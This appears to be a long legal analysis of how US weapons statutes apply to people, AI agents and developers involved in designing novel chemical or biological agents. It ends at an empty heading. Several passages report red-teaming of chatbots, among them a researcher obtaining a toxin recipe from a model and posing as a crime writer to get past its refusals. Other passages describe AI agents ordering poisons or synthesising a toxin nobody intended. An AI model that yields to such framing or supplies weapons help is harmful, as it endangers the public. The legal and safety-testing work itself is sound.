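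*Bond* therefore limits section 229 by the seriousness of the conduct. Roberts remarked that Bond's chemicals bore little resemblance to the deadly toxins that most concern the treaty, and a defendant with an unlisted chemical might cite that remark. The argument should fail for a newly designed nerve agent, which resembles the classic ones in its deadliness. It would probably succeed for a new skin irritant that somebody smeared on a neighbour's gate. A novel poison that kills one person in a private quarrel falls in between. The poison is deadlier than anything Bond used, but the killing is an ordinary murder that a state can prosecute, and *Bond* does not settle which fact should count for more.

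A federal appeals court has read the biological statute more broadly. In *United States v. Perez* (2022), the court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered two Facebook posts from April 2020 in which Christopher Perez falsely claimed to have paid someone with COVID-19 to lick items in San Antonio grocery stores. Prosecutors charged him under a federal hoax law, which applied only if the act he described would have broken another statute, such as BWATA, had it really happened. Perez relied on *Bond* to argue that it would not have. The court disagreed and upheld his conviction.

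*Perez* is the closest that an American appeals court has come to applying section 178's definition of a biological agent to something new. When Perez wrote his posts, scientists had known of the COVID-19 virus for only about four months, and it was not a select agent. His conviction could stand only if the virus still met the definition.

The case is a limited precedent because nobody had possessed or spread anything, and the ruling binds federal courts in only three states. The reasoning in *Bond* also fits a contagious organism poorly, because an outbreak does not stay local. A designed toxin doesn't spread from person to person, so a defendant who used a small amount on a single victim would have a better chance of persuading a court to follow *Bond*.

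### Agents that attack materials

Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) argue in *Redefining Biological Weapons* that the BWC has an "implicit focus" on disease in humans, animals and plants. The treaty might therefore not cover microbes engineered to corrode pipelines, concrete or electronics. They propose adding harm to "inanimate entities" to the treaty's understanding of a biological agent.

The answer differs from one text to another:

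| Text | People and animals | Plants | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article I | Covered | Covered | Names no target, so open to argument |
| CWC, Article II, and section 229F | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Section 178, biological agents | Covered | Covered | Covered expressly |
| Section 178, toxins | Covered | Covered | Probably not, since a toxin has to be poisonous |

American criminal law covers microbes that damage materials, but not chemicals that harm only materials or plants. Section 178 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code includes organisms that can cause deterioration of "material of any kind", which would cover a steel-corroding bacterium bred to attack a pipeline. A designed compound that destroys circuit boards but leaves people and animals unharmed is not a toxic chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention or section 229F, and neither is a weedkiller that harms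 only crops. Prosecutors would have to use ordinary laws against sabotage and criminal damage for both chemicals.

The BWC is less clear about agents that damage materials, but the better reading is that Article I covers a corrosive microbe made as a weapon. Article I does not limit the ban to agents that cause disease, and the preamble declares an aim of completely excluding the use of biological agents as weapons. When members have restated the scope of Article I at review conferences, they have mentioned agents that affect humans, animals or plants, but not materials. They did so to stress how wide the ban is, so it would be odd to treat their words as a limit. Congress included damage to materials in the 1989 Act's definition, and stated that one purpose of the Act was to implement the BWC. That is modest evidence of how one leading member understood the treaty, because the Act was also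 meant to protect the country against terrorism and may go beyond what the treaty requires. The BWC has no inspectorate or court that could confirm this reading, so a statement by the members would still be useful.

Borkar and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that select agent lists omit such microbes. Studying or using these microbes is therefore largely unregulated until someone shows a hostile purpose.

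They would also extend the treaty to computer code, but they combine two different situations. In one, an intruder hacks a DNA synthesis company and makes its machines print the genetic code for a toxin. Article I already covers the resulting toxin, because it applies whatever the method of production. Their other example is the 2017 NotPetya attack, in which malicious software halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck for months. Article I does not cover that attack, because it deprived people of a medicine without producing any agent or toxin.

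## When does a person who designs an agent with AI commit a crime?

Under American law, a person who designs a novel agent with AI and keeps the design as a file has probably not completed a weapons offence, even if they hope to hurt someone. A conviction becomes much more likely once they try to make or buy the physical agent. Two people who agree on a plan can be guilty earlier than one person working alone. If software carries out the steps, whoever instructed it is usually still responsible, but the weapons statutes do not apply when nobody knew what the software was making.

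### What prosecutors have to prove

Three provisions matter most for the user: sections 175(a) and 175(b) in BWATA, and section 229(a) in the CWCIA.

| Element | Section 175(a) | Section 175(b) | Section 229(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire, retain or possess | Possess | Much the same acts as 175(a), plus receive, own and use |
| Object | Biological agent, toxin or delivery system | Biological agent, toxin or delivery system | Toxic chemical, precursor, or a munition or equipment designed for them |
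| Mental state | Knowledge, plus a weapon purpose | Knowledge | Knowledge, with the purpose built into the definition of a chemical weapon |
| Peaceful purpose | Rules out a weapon purpose | Has to reasonably justify the type and quantity | Has to be the holder's real purpose, and the type and quantity have to fit it |
| Attempt and conspiracy | Included | Not mentioned | Included |

Section 175(a) requires both an act and a purpose. A scientist can grow a lethal bacterium to develop a vaccine without violating the section, but someone who grows the same bacterium to infect a rival risks life in prison. Prosecutors can prove the purpose from messages, purchases, false names and the lack of any innocent explanation.

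Whether someone violates section 175(b) depends on the material and the circumstances. Someone who makes a lethal toxin at home out of curiosity may not intend to make a weapon, but may still possess something that no peaceful purpose would justify. The US Code exempts an agent or toxin in its natural environment if nobody has cultivated, collected or extracted it, so a gardener does not commit a crime when a poisonous plant grows wild in the garden. That exemption would rarely help the maker of a designed agent, which has no natural environment.

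A hobbyist who tries to make such a toxin and fails does not violate section 175(b), because the section does not mention attempts and federal law has no general attempt offence. If two hobbyists agreed to make it, prosecutors could charge them under the general conspiracy statute, which carries up to five years in prison.

Under section 229(a), the purpose can also change after a lawful purchase. A chemist who bought a toxic solvent for work and later decides to poison someone with it possesses a chemical weapon from the moment of that decision. (*Bond* might still keep a minor local case out of federal court.)

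All three provisions require knowledge. The Supreme Court usually applies the word "knowingly" to each fact that makes conduct criminal, so the defendant must know that the material is harmful but need not know that a statute forbids it. Knowledge of harm is easy to show for ricin. With a molecule that nobody has made before, the defendant may have had only a model's prediction that it would be harmful. A chat log showing that the model rated the molecule as highly toxic, and that the defendant read the rating and continued, would be strong evidence of knowledge. Under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, a jury can also find knowledge when a defendant was aware of a high probability of a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it.

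### Is designing the same as developing?

A prosecutor whose only evidence is a file would have to rely on the word "develop", because a file is not an agent, a toxin or a toxic chemical.

Designing an agent arguably counts as developing it. Congress listed "develops" and "produces" separately, and courts try to give each word in a statute its own meaning. If developing an agent required a finished agent, "develops" would add little to "produces". People would also ordinarily say that an engineer who spent a year on drawings for a missile had been developing a missile.

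A defendant could argue that section 175(a) does not cover a design alone, because what it prohibits developing is an agent, toxin or delivery system. The other verbs, such as possess, transfer and stockpile, all involve something that physically exists or comes into existence. The defendant could also invoke the rule of lenity and Congress's statement that the Act does not restrain peaceful research.

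American courts have not settled when designing an agent becomes a crime. The most likely compromise is that "development" begins when someone starts working with physical material, before there is a finished weapon. Congress prohibited attempts separately, so a court could ask whether a dangerous designer's work amounted to an attempt, without stretching the meaning of "develop."

A file describing a new agent may prove little about whether anyone could make it or whether it would work. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who tests chatbots for dangerous answers, obtained from Claude a recipe for a new toxin adapted from a cancer drug. The toxin was meant to sterilise rodents, but Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of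 a New York Times investigation. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic disagreed, distinguishing between "plausible-sounding text" and what someone would need in order to act. A court would face the same disagreement, and a jury cannot tell from the text whether the toxin would work.

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or record, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused planned an attack. A saved design for a workable poison could fall within that section even if nobody had made the poison.

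### Attempt and the case of Cheng Le

In federal law, an attempt requires an intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it that goes beyond preparation. Many federal courts take their test from the Model Penal Code, a set of recommended criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, and ask whether the step strongly confirms the criminal intent. Recklessness is not enough for an attempt, because the accused has to want to do what the statute forbids.

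*United States v. Le* (2018) is an example of a strong attempt case. In December 2014, Cheng Le tried to buy ricin on a hidden online market from a seller who was an undercover FBI employee. In more than two dozen encrypted messages, Le told the seller that buyers were already lining up and wrote that "it is death itself we're selling here". He paid about $300 in Bitcoin and had the order posted to a Manhattan shop under a stolen identity. The FBI sent fake ricin, watched Le collect the parcel wearing latex gloves, and arrested him at his apartment.

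A jury convicted Le in 2015 of attempting to acquire a toxin for use as a weapon, and of two offences involving a stolen identity. The judge sentenced him to 16 years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he was the first person convicted at trial of such an attempt in the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan.

It made no difference that Le never came near any ricin from that seller. In an attempt case, courts generally judge the facts as the defendant believed them to be. The same approach would help a prosecutor charge someone who made an AI-designed poison that turned out to be harmless. But in *United States v. Oviedo* (1976), a federal appeals court threw out an attempt conviction against a man who had sold an undercover agent a substance that was not heroin, because his outward acts did not by themselves mark his conduct as criminal. Other courts have been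 less demanding, but a maker of harmless powder would certainly cite *Oviedo*. The prosecutor would then need clear evidence of intent beyond the powder itself, such as a false name or an incriminating message.

Le argued on appeal, relying on *Bond*, that helping one client to murder one person was a local crime. His appeal did not concern the test for attempt. The appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont disagreed with him because he had used the internet to find and buy the toxin and the Postal Service to receive it. Most people who ordered materials for an AI-designed toxin would use similar channels, so *Le* weakens the *Bond* defence even when there is only one victim.

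The court also held that the conviction would stand even if it read the biological statute as narrowly as the Supreme Court had read the chemical one. It relied partly on ricin being listed in Schedule 1 of the CWC and on the federal select agent list. A novel toxin would be on neither list, so prosecutors would have to prove its deadliness with expert evidence. *Le* also carries less weight as precedent because Le had not raised his arguments at trial, so the appeals court reviewed them only for plain error.

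### Why a chatbot cannot be a co-conspirator

Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more persons to commit a crime. In law, a chatbot is not a person and cannot agree to anything, so a user who spends months planning an attack with one has not conspired with it. Federal courts apply a similar rule to undercover officers, who only pretend to agree, so Le could not have conspired with the FBI employee who posed as his supplier.

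A person who works with a human partner can become guilty of a crime earlier than one who works alone. Many conspiracy laws require an overt act, meaning a step by one of the partners to carry out the plan. Section 175(a) does not mention one, and in *Whitfield v. United States* (2005) the Supreme Court declined to add that requirement to a money laundering statute that also did not mention one. On that reasoning, two friends who have a toxin design and sincerely agree to make it into a weapon are guilty as soon as they agree, while a lone designer with the same design and intention might not have committed a crime yet.

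This difference made sense when extra skill and encouragement usually came from a partner. A group was more dangerous than an individual, and its members were less likely to back out. A capable AI system can supply much of the skill, and perhaps some of the encouragement, without creating a conspiracy.

Prosecutors will therefore look for any human helper. After the 2025 bombing of a California fertility clinic, in which someone had allegedly used a chatbot to research explosives, they charged a man from Washington State with providing material support to terrorists, according to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). The government accused him of helping to plot and carry out the attack. Although the case involved explosives and a different statute, it shows that prosecutors could charge the human supplier but had no equivalent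 charge to bring against the chatbot.

### A user who only asks

If a curious user asks a chatbot how someone might design a new nerve agent, reads the answer and does nothing more, they have not acquired, made or possessed anything the statutes cover. They have not attempted a crime either, because they did not intend one or take a step towards one.

A Wall Street Journal investigation found that hundreds of people worldwide had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, with most asking about poisons (Pearl, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026). OpenAI suspended the accounts (The Decoder, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*). One user received detailed guidance on ricin and then expressed a wish to kill their parents (Digi.no, *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen*, 2026). No American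 law directly required OpenAI to tell the authorities. In May 2026, Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats.

The user who spoke of killing their parents had moved beyond curiosity, but a wish is not a substantial step. A prosecutor might consider the word "threatens", which is in both weapons statutes. A threat under section 175(a) must be a threat to do something the section forbids, such as making or acquiring a toxin for use as a weapon. It is also unclear whether a message to an AI counts as a threat, because people normally make threats to other people, and a user may believe that nobody else will read the chat.

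A Florida prosecution may help answer that question, although it does not involve the weapons statutes. In October 2026 a woman faced up to 15 years in prison after Anthropic reported an alleged threat of a mass shooting in her conversation with Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). Florida law covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. Whether a private chat qualifies may depend on what users know about a company's monitoring.

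Even a lawful question can later become evidence. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a man named Lidderdale, who had threatened to shoot officials and to poison them with a chemical agent. Investigators found on his devices that he had discussed his crimes with ChatGPT and asked about potential charges. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), an analysis from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In cases like these, a chat log may give a jury direct evidence of purpose, which prosecutors would otherwise have to piece together.

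### A user who designs and saves

A second user asks a biological design tool for a toxin that would be hard to treat, chooses the best candidate and saves it. A user who did this out of curiosity or for research has committed no offence. If the user intends to poison somebody, the government could charge an attempt under section 175(a), or under section 229(a) because a designed toxin may also be a toxic chemical.

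The prosecution would have to prove both intent and a substantial step, and the step would be harder to prove. The second user has only saved a design, whereas Le had negotiated, paid, arranged a false identity and collected a parcel. Because making a physical product remains difficult, a court could reasonably regard the design as preparation. It might decide otherwise if the user had also, for example, studied a particular victim's routine, applied for a laboratory account under a false name or asked a supplier for a quote.

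How much an AI system helps can affect the user's own guilt. The prosecution's case would be stronger if the software had narrowed thousands of possibilities to one candidate that a laboratory could make the next day, because saving a file is easier to call a substantial step when the design is closer to a finished product. However, a jury would need reliable expert evidence of how close it was, and the user would also have to believe that the design was close to working.

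### A user who orders materials

A third user orders what the design requires. The chemical statute applies earlier than the biological one because it also covers precursors. A user who receives an ordinary laboratory chemical, intending to make it into a poison for an attack, may have committed the offence as soon as it arrives. A prosecutor would have to prove that intention and show that the chemical could take part in making a toxic product.

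A person making a designed virus might first receive short pieces of DNA that are harmless on their own. Section 178 covers synthesised components of a microorganism, but only if they can cause harm, and a defence lawyer would argue that these fragments cannot. The safer charge would be an attempt to develop, produce or acquire a biological agent for use as a weapon. Someone who has paid for a set of fragments chosen to make one dangerous virus, and lied to the supplier about why, has gone well beyond preparation.

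The clearest reported case involving a chatbot comes from India and concerned a known poison. ORF's *Foiled Ricin Terror Plot* describes how police in Gujarat stopped a car on 7 November 2025 and found three pistols, ammunition and four litres of castor oil. They accused a 35-year-old doctor of trying to extract ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI responded that, judging by public reports, the information was already available online.

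In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged the doctor and two other men, whom it accused of working with foreign handlers (News On AIR, *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot*, 2026). According to ORF, police used India's anti-terrorism act, penal code and arms act at the time of the arrests. An American prosecutor with the same evidence could charge an attempt under section 175(a), and probably a conspiracy too, because the alleged plot involved several people. The chatbot conversations would matter mainly as a record of what the doctor wanted to know.

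Prosecutors have fewer charges available when an agent is unlisted. A federal grand jury in Ohio recently charged a man over ricin with two offences, one under the biological weapons statute and one for possession by a restricted person (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). Prosecutors could still win on the second charge if the jury doubted their account of the man's purpose, but they could not bring that charge over a newly designed toxin.

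### What counts as genuine research

The same materials can be evidence of a crime or part of a safety demonstration, depending on the person's purpose. In 2023 Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help with assembling a pathogen that could cause mass death. He put the unassembled biological pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. Esvelt's purpose was protective, since he wanted to warn the government. If someone else had packed the same tubes for an attack, prosecutors would have had a good case for charging them with attempt.

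Sections 175(b) and 175(c) protect "bona fide research" but do not define it. The research must be genuine, but neither section requires a university post, a licence or a scientific degree, so an amateur can use the exception. A person with no project notes, safety precautions or coherent research question will find it harder to convince a jury that the research was genuine, especially when the material is lethal and the quantity is large.

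Investigators have misjudged unusual work before. Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, kept harmless bacteria and laboratory equipment for exhibitions about biotechnology. In 2004 investigators cited section 175 in subpoenas to his associates. The grand jury charged him only with mail and wire fraud, and a judge dismissed those charges in 2008. That the case took four years to resolve helps explain why scientists worry about broadly worded criminal laws, even those with exceptions.

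A remark in *Le* could make that worry worse. The appeals court wrote that section 175(c) in effect "presumes" that a toxin is for use as a weapon unless a permitted purpose applies. A scientist still does not have to prove innocence, though the remark might suggest so when read on its own. The Constitution requires the government to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and weapon use is an element of section 175(a). Le did not dispute that his purpose fell within the definition, so the court did not need to decide who has to prove what. The remark is better read to mean that section 175(c) leaves no neutral category between peaceful purposes and weapon use.

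The law is harder to apply to someone who makes a new toxin in a garage out of pure curiosity, because that person is not planning violence and curiosity also drives much legitimate science. Section 175(b) would probably decide the case, since prosecutors could argue that curiosity did not reasonably justify that type or quantity of toxin. Section 175(b) would not cover someone who only designed the toxin, because that person would not possess any.

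AI use makes it easier to invent a claim of research, but also easier to check one. Esvelt sometimes poses as a crime writer or an ethicist when he tests chatbots, so a false story in a transcript does not prove a criminal purpose. But a poisoner can also claim to have been testing safeguards. A jury would have to compare the transcript with the person's other conduct, including whether they told colleagues or the AI company, published anything, kept the material secure, or bought more than the stated work required.

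### When an AI agent or a laboratory does the work

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who gets someone else to carry out a crime unknowingly is responsible for it. If a poisoner gives a nurse a contaminated syringe and the nurse injects a patient in good faith, the law treats the poisoner as the killer. The federal version, section 2(b) of title 18, makes a person punishable as a principal for wilfully causing an act that would be a crime if that person had performed it directly.

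A user who tells an AI agent to obtain a poison for a murder can be guilty of producing or acquiring it without touching it. If the agent orders the poison from a contract laboratory whose staff believe they are making a drug ingredient, the doctrine of innocent agency treats their acts as the user's. The AI agent itself is a tool, like the timer on a bomb, so its intent is not at issue. If the product is in a laboratory's freezer, the user may also possess it in law, provided that the user has the power and the intention to control it.

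Automation makes it harder to judge when an attempt begins. An ordinary poisoner takes many steps, and each one gives the police something to find and the poisoner a chance to stop. With a sufficiently capable AI system, the user may only have to give an instruction. Under the Model Penal Code, asking an innocent agent to carry out part of a crime can count as the substantial step required for an attempt. That provision was written with people in mind, but its reasoning fits software that can complete the job unaided.

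If the AI refuses, the user might still be guilty, just as Le was guilty even though his supplier would never have sent ricin. But a single typed request is weak evidence of a firm intention, because safety testers, novelists and teenagers also type alarming things. A court should want further evidence, such as a payment method, access to a real laboratory or repeated efforts to get round the refusal. The federal offence of solicitation would not cover a request to an AI, because it requires the accused to have urged another person to commit a violent crime.

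Federal courts generally do not accept a change of heart as a defence to attempt once someone has taken a substantial step towards the crime with the necessary intent. If a user has second thoughts when an AI agent is already placing orders, they have to stop it quickly to prevent a more serious crime, and they may still be guilty of attempt.

Criminal liability is harder to establish when the user's instructions are vague. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for "something that will make my competitor's staff too ill to work" and never reads the plan. The user intends harm and has asked for a means of causing it, so a conviction is plausible even though the software chose the substance. Now suppose the user asks only for a strong industrial cleaner, and the agent orders an exceptionally poisonous one. This user doesn't know about the danger, unless they suspected it and avoided finding out.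 Conscious avoidance can stand in for knowledge of a fact, but it is a weak basis for finding the intent that an attempt requires.

### What a company knows

If the user is a company, it can be convicted too. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), American courts have been able to convict a corporation for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors must usually show that one employee had the necessary mental state.

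In an automated laboratory, it may be impossible to show that any one person had the required knowledge or purpose. A salesperson might know that a customer gave an odd explanation, a technician might know that the product was unusual, and a hazard warning might sit unread in the software's log. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew and attribute it all to the bank. Other courts have been wary of this approach, and it does not help prove purpose, because several people's innocent intentions cannot be combined into an intent to make a weapon.

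No employee knew about the unread warning, which raises the question of whether the laboratory did. Mihailis Diamantis argued in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that the law should sometimes treat the algorithms a company uses as part of the company's mind. A hazard that the laboratory's software had identified could then count as something the laboratory knew. This would stop companies from reducing their criminal exposure by replacing employees with software. But software may record millions of predictions, many of them wrong. Treating each one as knowledge would make companies responsible for warnings that no reasonable person could have picked out, and might encourage them to run fewer checks.

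### When nobody meant any harm

Suppose a drug company uses an AI-run laboratory to find a better painkiller. The software designs and makes thousands of molecules. OpenAI's harmless experiment at Ginkgo Bioworks shows that this scale is realistic. One of the molecules is a potent poison, but no one at the company chose it or knew that it existed.

Neither weapons statute applies when the company makes the poison by accident, because it does not know what it has made and has a peaceful purpose. Once somebody discovers what is in the vial, the company knowingly possesses the poison and needs a legitimate reason to keep it, such as studying how it works or holding it safely until disposal.

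If somebody dies, state prosecutors could consider manslaughter or negligent homicide charges, and the victim's family could sue. Some states also punish people who recklessly endanger others, even if nobody gets hurt. These laws narrow the gap, which mainly concerns careless automation before an injury and an AI agent that produces something dangerous for reasons no person gave it. In the second case, there might be a weapon in the ordinary sense that no person intended to make.

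Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered punishing AI systems themselves in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but preferred more modest changes, including wider civil liability and new offences for the people responsible for AI systems. Their caution is sensible. A court can imprison a person and fine a company that has money, but switching off a program does not require a criminal trial. Convicting the software could also distract from the people who chose to run it without adequate checks.

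*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving AI agents legal duties but not legal rights, and designing them to refuse illegal actions. Such an agent should refuse to order materials for a poison even if its user insists. This would help where an action is clearly illegal, but the painkiller example is harder because making an unknown molecule for medical research is lawful, and an agent that obeyed the law perfectly could still make a toxic one by mistake.

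Congress could instead create a lesser offence for people who recklessly run automated synthesis without reasonable hazard checks. It could go further and punish managers without proof of a guilty state of mind, as federal law already does for some food and drug violations. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodent contamination in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem.

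Recklessness is a better standard than strict liability for a new criminal offence. A food company knows in advance that it must keep rats out of its warehouse, but a research laboratory may learn that a new molecule is poisonous only by making it. A strict liability offence could punish careful scientists for discoveries they could not have predicted, and the largest companies could most easily afford legal protection. A recklessness offence would punish only people who saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway. It would still depend on an agreed standard for hazard checks, which is difficult to write for substances that nobody has tested.

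## Can a developer be liable for what its model helps others to make?

A developer that knows only that some customers may misuse its model has probably committed no crime under American law. That changes if the developer learns that a particular customer wants a weapon and keeps helping. The charge would then depend partly on whether the customer wants a chemical or an organism, because the chemical and biological weapons statutes have different rules for helpers. Victims who sue usually have to prove less about what the developer knew, so a developer is more likely to lose a civil case than a criminal one.

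### The two assistance clauses, word by word

The clause on biological weapons is in section 175(a) of the US Code, and the one on chemical weapons is in section 229(a)(2).

| | Section 175(a), biological | Section 229(a)(2), chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | "assists" | "assist or induce, in any way" |
| Who gets the help | "a foreign state or any organization" | "any person" |
| What the help is for | Developing, making, holding or passing on an agent for use as a weapon | Much the same acts, plus using a chemical weapon or threatening to |
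| Mental state | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| Trying to help but failing | Covered | Apparently not covered |

For AI, the most important difference between the two clauses is who receives the help. The biological clause doesn't cover help to a lone user, because Title 18 defines an organization as a person other than an individual. It does cover a developer that knowingly helps a company, a university or an established terrorist group. Two friends working together are a harder case, since a court would have to decide whether they are an association. The chemical clause covers help to individuals too, because "person" in the chemical weapons Act includes both individuals and corporations.

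The wording of the U.S. law seems to come from the treaties. The BWC's ban on assistance refers to helping states, groups of states and international organisations, while the CWC's refers to helping "anyone". Congress put the narrower clause in the original biological weapons Act and has not widened that clause in later amendments to the section.

The chemical clause also covers more kinds of help. "In any way" sets no minimum, so a prosecutor could argue that one useful answer is enough. "Induce" would cover a developer that knowingly pushed a hesitant user into going ahead. The biological clause, however, is broader on attempts. It extends to anyone who attempts "to do the same", and the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* applies those words to helpers as well as makers. The chemical section punishes attempts to break its main ban, which does not include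 assisting, so a developer that tried to help a poisoner and failed might not be liable under it.

Because a designed toxin may also be a toxic chemical, the gap for lone users mainly concerns viruses and bacteria.

LawAI found it unclear whether courts would accept the argument that publicly releasing a model useful for weapons work amounts to knowingly assisting that work. Prosecutions under the two statutes have typically concerned people who had the material or were thought to have it, so there is little case law on any kind of assistance.

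### Other federal crimes that cover helpers

Three general provisions could fill the gap.

| Provision | What the helper does | Mental state | Must the user have committed a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2 | Aids, abets, counsels or induces a federal crime | Intent to help the crime succeed | Yes, though a criminal attempt is enough |
| Section 2339A | Provides material support, including services and expert advice | Knowledge or intent that the support is for a listed crime | No |
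| Section 842(p), general teaching | Teaches or distributes information on making or using a weapon of mass destruction | Intent that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence | No |
| Section 842(p), teaching a particular person | Gives that person the same kind of information | Knowledge that the person intends such a crime | No |

Section 2 applies to federal crimes generally and punishes a helper as if the helper had committed the crime, so it covers help to a lone user with a biological weapon. A defence lawyer would have only a weak argument that Congress chose to punish only those who help states and organisations, because the assistance clause covers cases that section 2 may not. Section 2 applies only when there is a crime under American law, and a foreign government that makes weapons on its own soil may not commit one.

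Intent is the harder part of section 2. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone who actively takes part in a crime, with full knowledge of it beforehand, has the necessary intent. It left open whether the same is true of someone who helps only incidentally, such as a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring what the gun is for. A developer that knowingly keeps a dangerous customer for the subscription fee seems to be in a similar position.

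Section 2339A avoids much of this difficulty, because knowledge is enough. Its list of crimes includes both section 175 and section 229. The definition of expert advice covers advice derived from scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge, which is a fair description of what a user wants from a model. The section's title refers to terrorists, but the user need not belong to a group or have a political motive. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or life if somebody dies. For a developer that knowingly helped a lone user make a virus as a weapon, this is probably the best fit. (A neighbouring section, 2339B, punishes support for foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist. There the supporter only has to know of the designation or of the group's terrorism.)

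Congress passed section 842(p) in 1999 with bomb-making manuals in mind, and it carries up to 20 years in prison. It covers novel agents because its definition of a weapon of mass destruction includes weapons that use poisonous chemicals to kill or seriously injure, and any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin as section 178 defines them. A company violates it only if it wants a violent crime to follow or knows that the recipient intends one, so the section does not cover a company that publishes dangerous information carelessly.

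### When does a supplier share in a customer's crime?

Courts have long dealt with merchants who sell ordinary goods to criminals. The recent leading cases are civil, but the Supreme Court has described the civil and criminal rules on aiding and abetting as roughly similar, but not identical. The law firm Rieders Travis quotes the passage.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether Facebook, Twitter and Google could be liable for an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family had sued under a statute that allows damages against those who aid terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the group recruited and raised money on their platforms. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious,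 voluntary and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the family had mostly alleged a failure to act. It also reasoned that the less a defendant helped, the more a plaintiff has to prove about the defendant's state of mind.

Those platforms carried messages that the group had written and matched them to readers, whereas a chatbot composes its own answer to each user's question, and that difference could matter. The justices also noted that nobody had accused the group of using the platforms to plan the attack, but a person who designs a poison with a model has used the model for the crime itself.

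Two years later, Mexico's government lost a similar argument against American gunmakers. Mexico alleged that the companies supplied dealers who sold illegally to traffickers, failed to control their distributors, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to cartels (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). The justices had little doubt that some illegal sales happened and that the manufacturers knew it. They ruled against Mexico because it had not identified particular criminal sales or shown that the manufacturers could tell which dealers were making them. The Court explained that an ordinary merchant does not become liable simply by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

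A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), criticised the Court for treating the gunmakers' conduct as a mere failure to act, and argued that this widened already extensive protections. The criticism also has some force for AI, because a company decides to release a model without safeguards, and calling that a failure to prevent misuse hides the decision.

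Suppliers are held liable when they go beyond ordinary trade. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that had sold a doctor far more morphine than a small-town practice could use. The company offered bulk discounts and kept selling to him after the government warned it that doctors like him were using it as a source.

In *Atchley v. AstraZeneca* (2022), Americans injured in Iraq and the families of some who died there accused medical supply companies of giving cash and free goods to a health ministry controlled by a militia that attacked them. A federal appeals court let the case proceed. As LawAI summarises the court's test, the defendant had to be generally aware of its role in an illegal activity and to assist the main violation knowingly and substantially. In 2024 the Supreme Court vacated the decision and told the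 appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Taamneh*, so the 2022 opinion is no longer binding. Its facts are still a useful contrast with *Taamneh*, because the companies allegedly bribed a ministry rather than offering the same service to everybody.

### How far does the Cox ruling carry?

The newest of these cases looks the most favorable to AI companies. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices over about two years, each identifying a connection used to pirate music. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the finding of liability in March 2026.

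Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged them to infringe or sold a service "tailored" to infringement, meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. A general chatbot clearly has too many lawful uses to be considered tailored to misuse, but a model trained only to propose nerve agents might be.

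But Thomas was interpreting the Copyright Act, which has no provision on people who help others infringe. The majority reasoned that Congress usually creates this kind of liability expressly and that judges should be slow to extend it. Congress did so in section 229(a)(2) and chose "knowingly" as the required mental state. A developer that relied on *Cox* in a chemical weapons case would be asking the court to apply a rule from a music piracy case instead of the words of the statute.

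Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion, which only Justice Jackson joined, is a better guide to the weapons offences because it applies the general law of aiding and abetting. She wrote that a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. Cox did not have that kind of knowledge because a notice identified a household, a hospital or even a smaller internet company, and it could not tell who there had done the downloading.

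### A hosted model, with and without a warning

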